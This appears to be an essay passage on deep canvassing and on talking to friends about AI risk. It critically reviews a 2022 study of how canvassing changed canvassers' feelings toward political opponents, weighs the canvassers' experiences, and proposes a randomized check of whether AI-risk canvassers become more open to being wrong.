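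For a story to serve as an illustration, the speaker has to say what it is an example of, how typical it is and what it leaves unsettled. The speaker also has to volunteer the strongest reason to discount it. This matters more between friends, because a friend is likely to take the story on trust. People who have relied on someone's advice about jobs or doctors for ten years may extend the same trust to that person's views on AI, where it hasn't been earned. But friends also have more time than canvassers, and can send an article afterward, along with the best one they know from the other side.

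### Being willing to be persuaded

The charge of manipulation is much weaker if the persuader might also change their mind. The deep canvassing script leaves little room for this. The canvasser asks for ratings but never gives one, and an organization that sends people out to win support for a policy has already chosen its position.

One reader told Samin's chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that this was a very dumb idea and should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the reader that all six were loaded, even though they already agreed on what to do. A curious person would have asked why the reader thought one chamber was empty.

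A friend can do better by giving their own estimate of the risk, naming something that would lower it and asking the other person to do the same. This is sincere only if the friend can remember a time they lowered their estimate, or can at least state the best objection in a way a skeptic would accept. The friend also has to accept that they may end the conversation less worried, without having changed the other person's mind.

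### Activists in three campaigns

In a 2022 study, Kalla and Broockman examined whether these conversations change the people who conduct them. Canvassers in three campaigns rated their feelings toward several groups from 0 to 100 before training and again after the campaign. They were paid to change voters' views on immigration or win support for Joe Biden. Most were liberal, and none called themselves conservative. The study's *Online Appendix* gives the results for each campaign.

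| Campaign | Canvassers | Average conversations each | Change toward Trump supporters | Change toward Republican voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, at the door, early 2020 | 23 | 6 | +9.6 (3.2) | +3.7 (3.1) |
| Immigration, by phone, summer 2020 | 23 | 9 | +3.0 (2.8) | +2.1 (3.3) |
| Biden, by phone, fall 2020 | 104 | 23 | +3.7 (1.9) | +4.2 (1.8) |
| All three | 150 | – | +4.5 (1.5) | +3.8 (1.4) |

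The pooled changes are statistically significant but modest. Feelings toward Trump supporters rose from about 18 to 22, which is still very cold. Kalla and Broockman point out that the gap between the canvassers' feelings toward the two sides shrank by as much as it had grown nationally in a decade or more. Feelings toward Democrats and Trump's opponents did not clearly change, so the canvassers had not simply warmed to everyone.

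Kalla and Broockman think this effect came from hearing voters' stories. Voters told a story in 74 percent of the conversations. When the Biden canvassers said what had surprised them most, 26 percent described an emotional connection with voters, and another 12 percent said voters were more varied than expected.

The study had no comparison group, so anything else that happened between the two surveys could have contributed to the change in canvassers' feelings. Kalla and Broockman argue that the 2020 election, which they call the only salient event, should have made canvassers more hostile, but this overlooks the pandemic. The door-to-door canvassers, whose feelings toward Trump supporters changed the most, answered their second survey in the last ten days of March 2020, when much of the country was shutting down, and nobody knows whether that made them warmer or colder toward their opponents.

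In the first two campaigns, canvassers who had more conversations than the median warmed toward Trump supporters by 10.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Kalla and Broockman take this as a sign that the conversations mattered more than the training. But the two groups had only 17 and 20 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who enjoyed talking to opponents may also have made more calls.

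About a third of the Biden canvassers never answered the second survey. They started with political attitudes similar to those of the canvassers who did answer, but they may have had worse experiences. In the two immigration campaigns, canvassers took the second survey a median of 15 days after their last conversation, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

### What canvassers go through

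When asked what had surprised them, seven percent of the Biden canvassers gave negative answers, and one mentioned "vitriol and racism" from some voters. Another described the "emotional labor" of the work. Their trainers had stressed not arguing and had tried to help them process difficult calls.

Leaving a hostile remark unanswered can feel like agreeing with it, and this is harder for some canvassers than for others. In the summer 2020 campaign, 11 of the 23 canvassers in the study were immigrants. They had to listen without judgment to whatever voters said about immigrants.

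For *The Collective Courage of Deep Canvassing*, Brock-Petroshius and Diebold (2026) held focus groups with 13 people who had canvassed for alternatives to jail in Los Angeles County. The canvassers found the work emotionally and physically demanding but rewarding, a "good challenge" that the group's support made possible. People who tried canvassing once and hated it are less likely to join a focus group, so the typical experience may be worse than these accounts suggest.

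Some canvassers value the restraint itself. In Plum Village's *Deep Listening to our Differences*, a Buddhist who spent eight days canvassing in Michigan describes learning to listen without the usual political back-and-forth, and says mindfulness practice felt necessary to do it. Someone talking to friends about AI risk usually has neither the training nor a group to go back to. The remarks they leave unanswered are more likely to be false claims about AI than insults, and their silence could mislead the friend. Saying "I see that differently, but go on" avoids misleading the friend without starting an argument.

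None of this research shows that canvassers became more open to being wrong. Kalla and Broockman report that canvassers felt warmer toward opponents, but not that they came to doubt their own views on immigration policy or Biden. A person can come to like skeptics of AI risk and still dismiss their arguments. The theory behind deep canvassing suggests that canvassers could become more certain. If voters persuade themselves by saying a conclusion aloud, canvassers who make the same case in 23 conversations should persuade themselves too.

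A group that canvasses on AI risk could easily check this by randomly assigning half of its volunteers to start a month later. It could ask all the volunteers for their own estimate of the risk before the first half begins and again before the second half does. It could also ask them to write down the best objection they know, and see whether those who had been listening to skeptics gave better answers.
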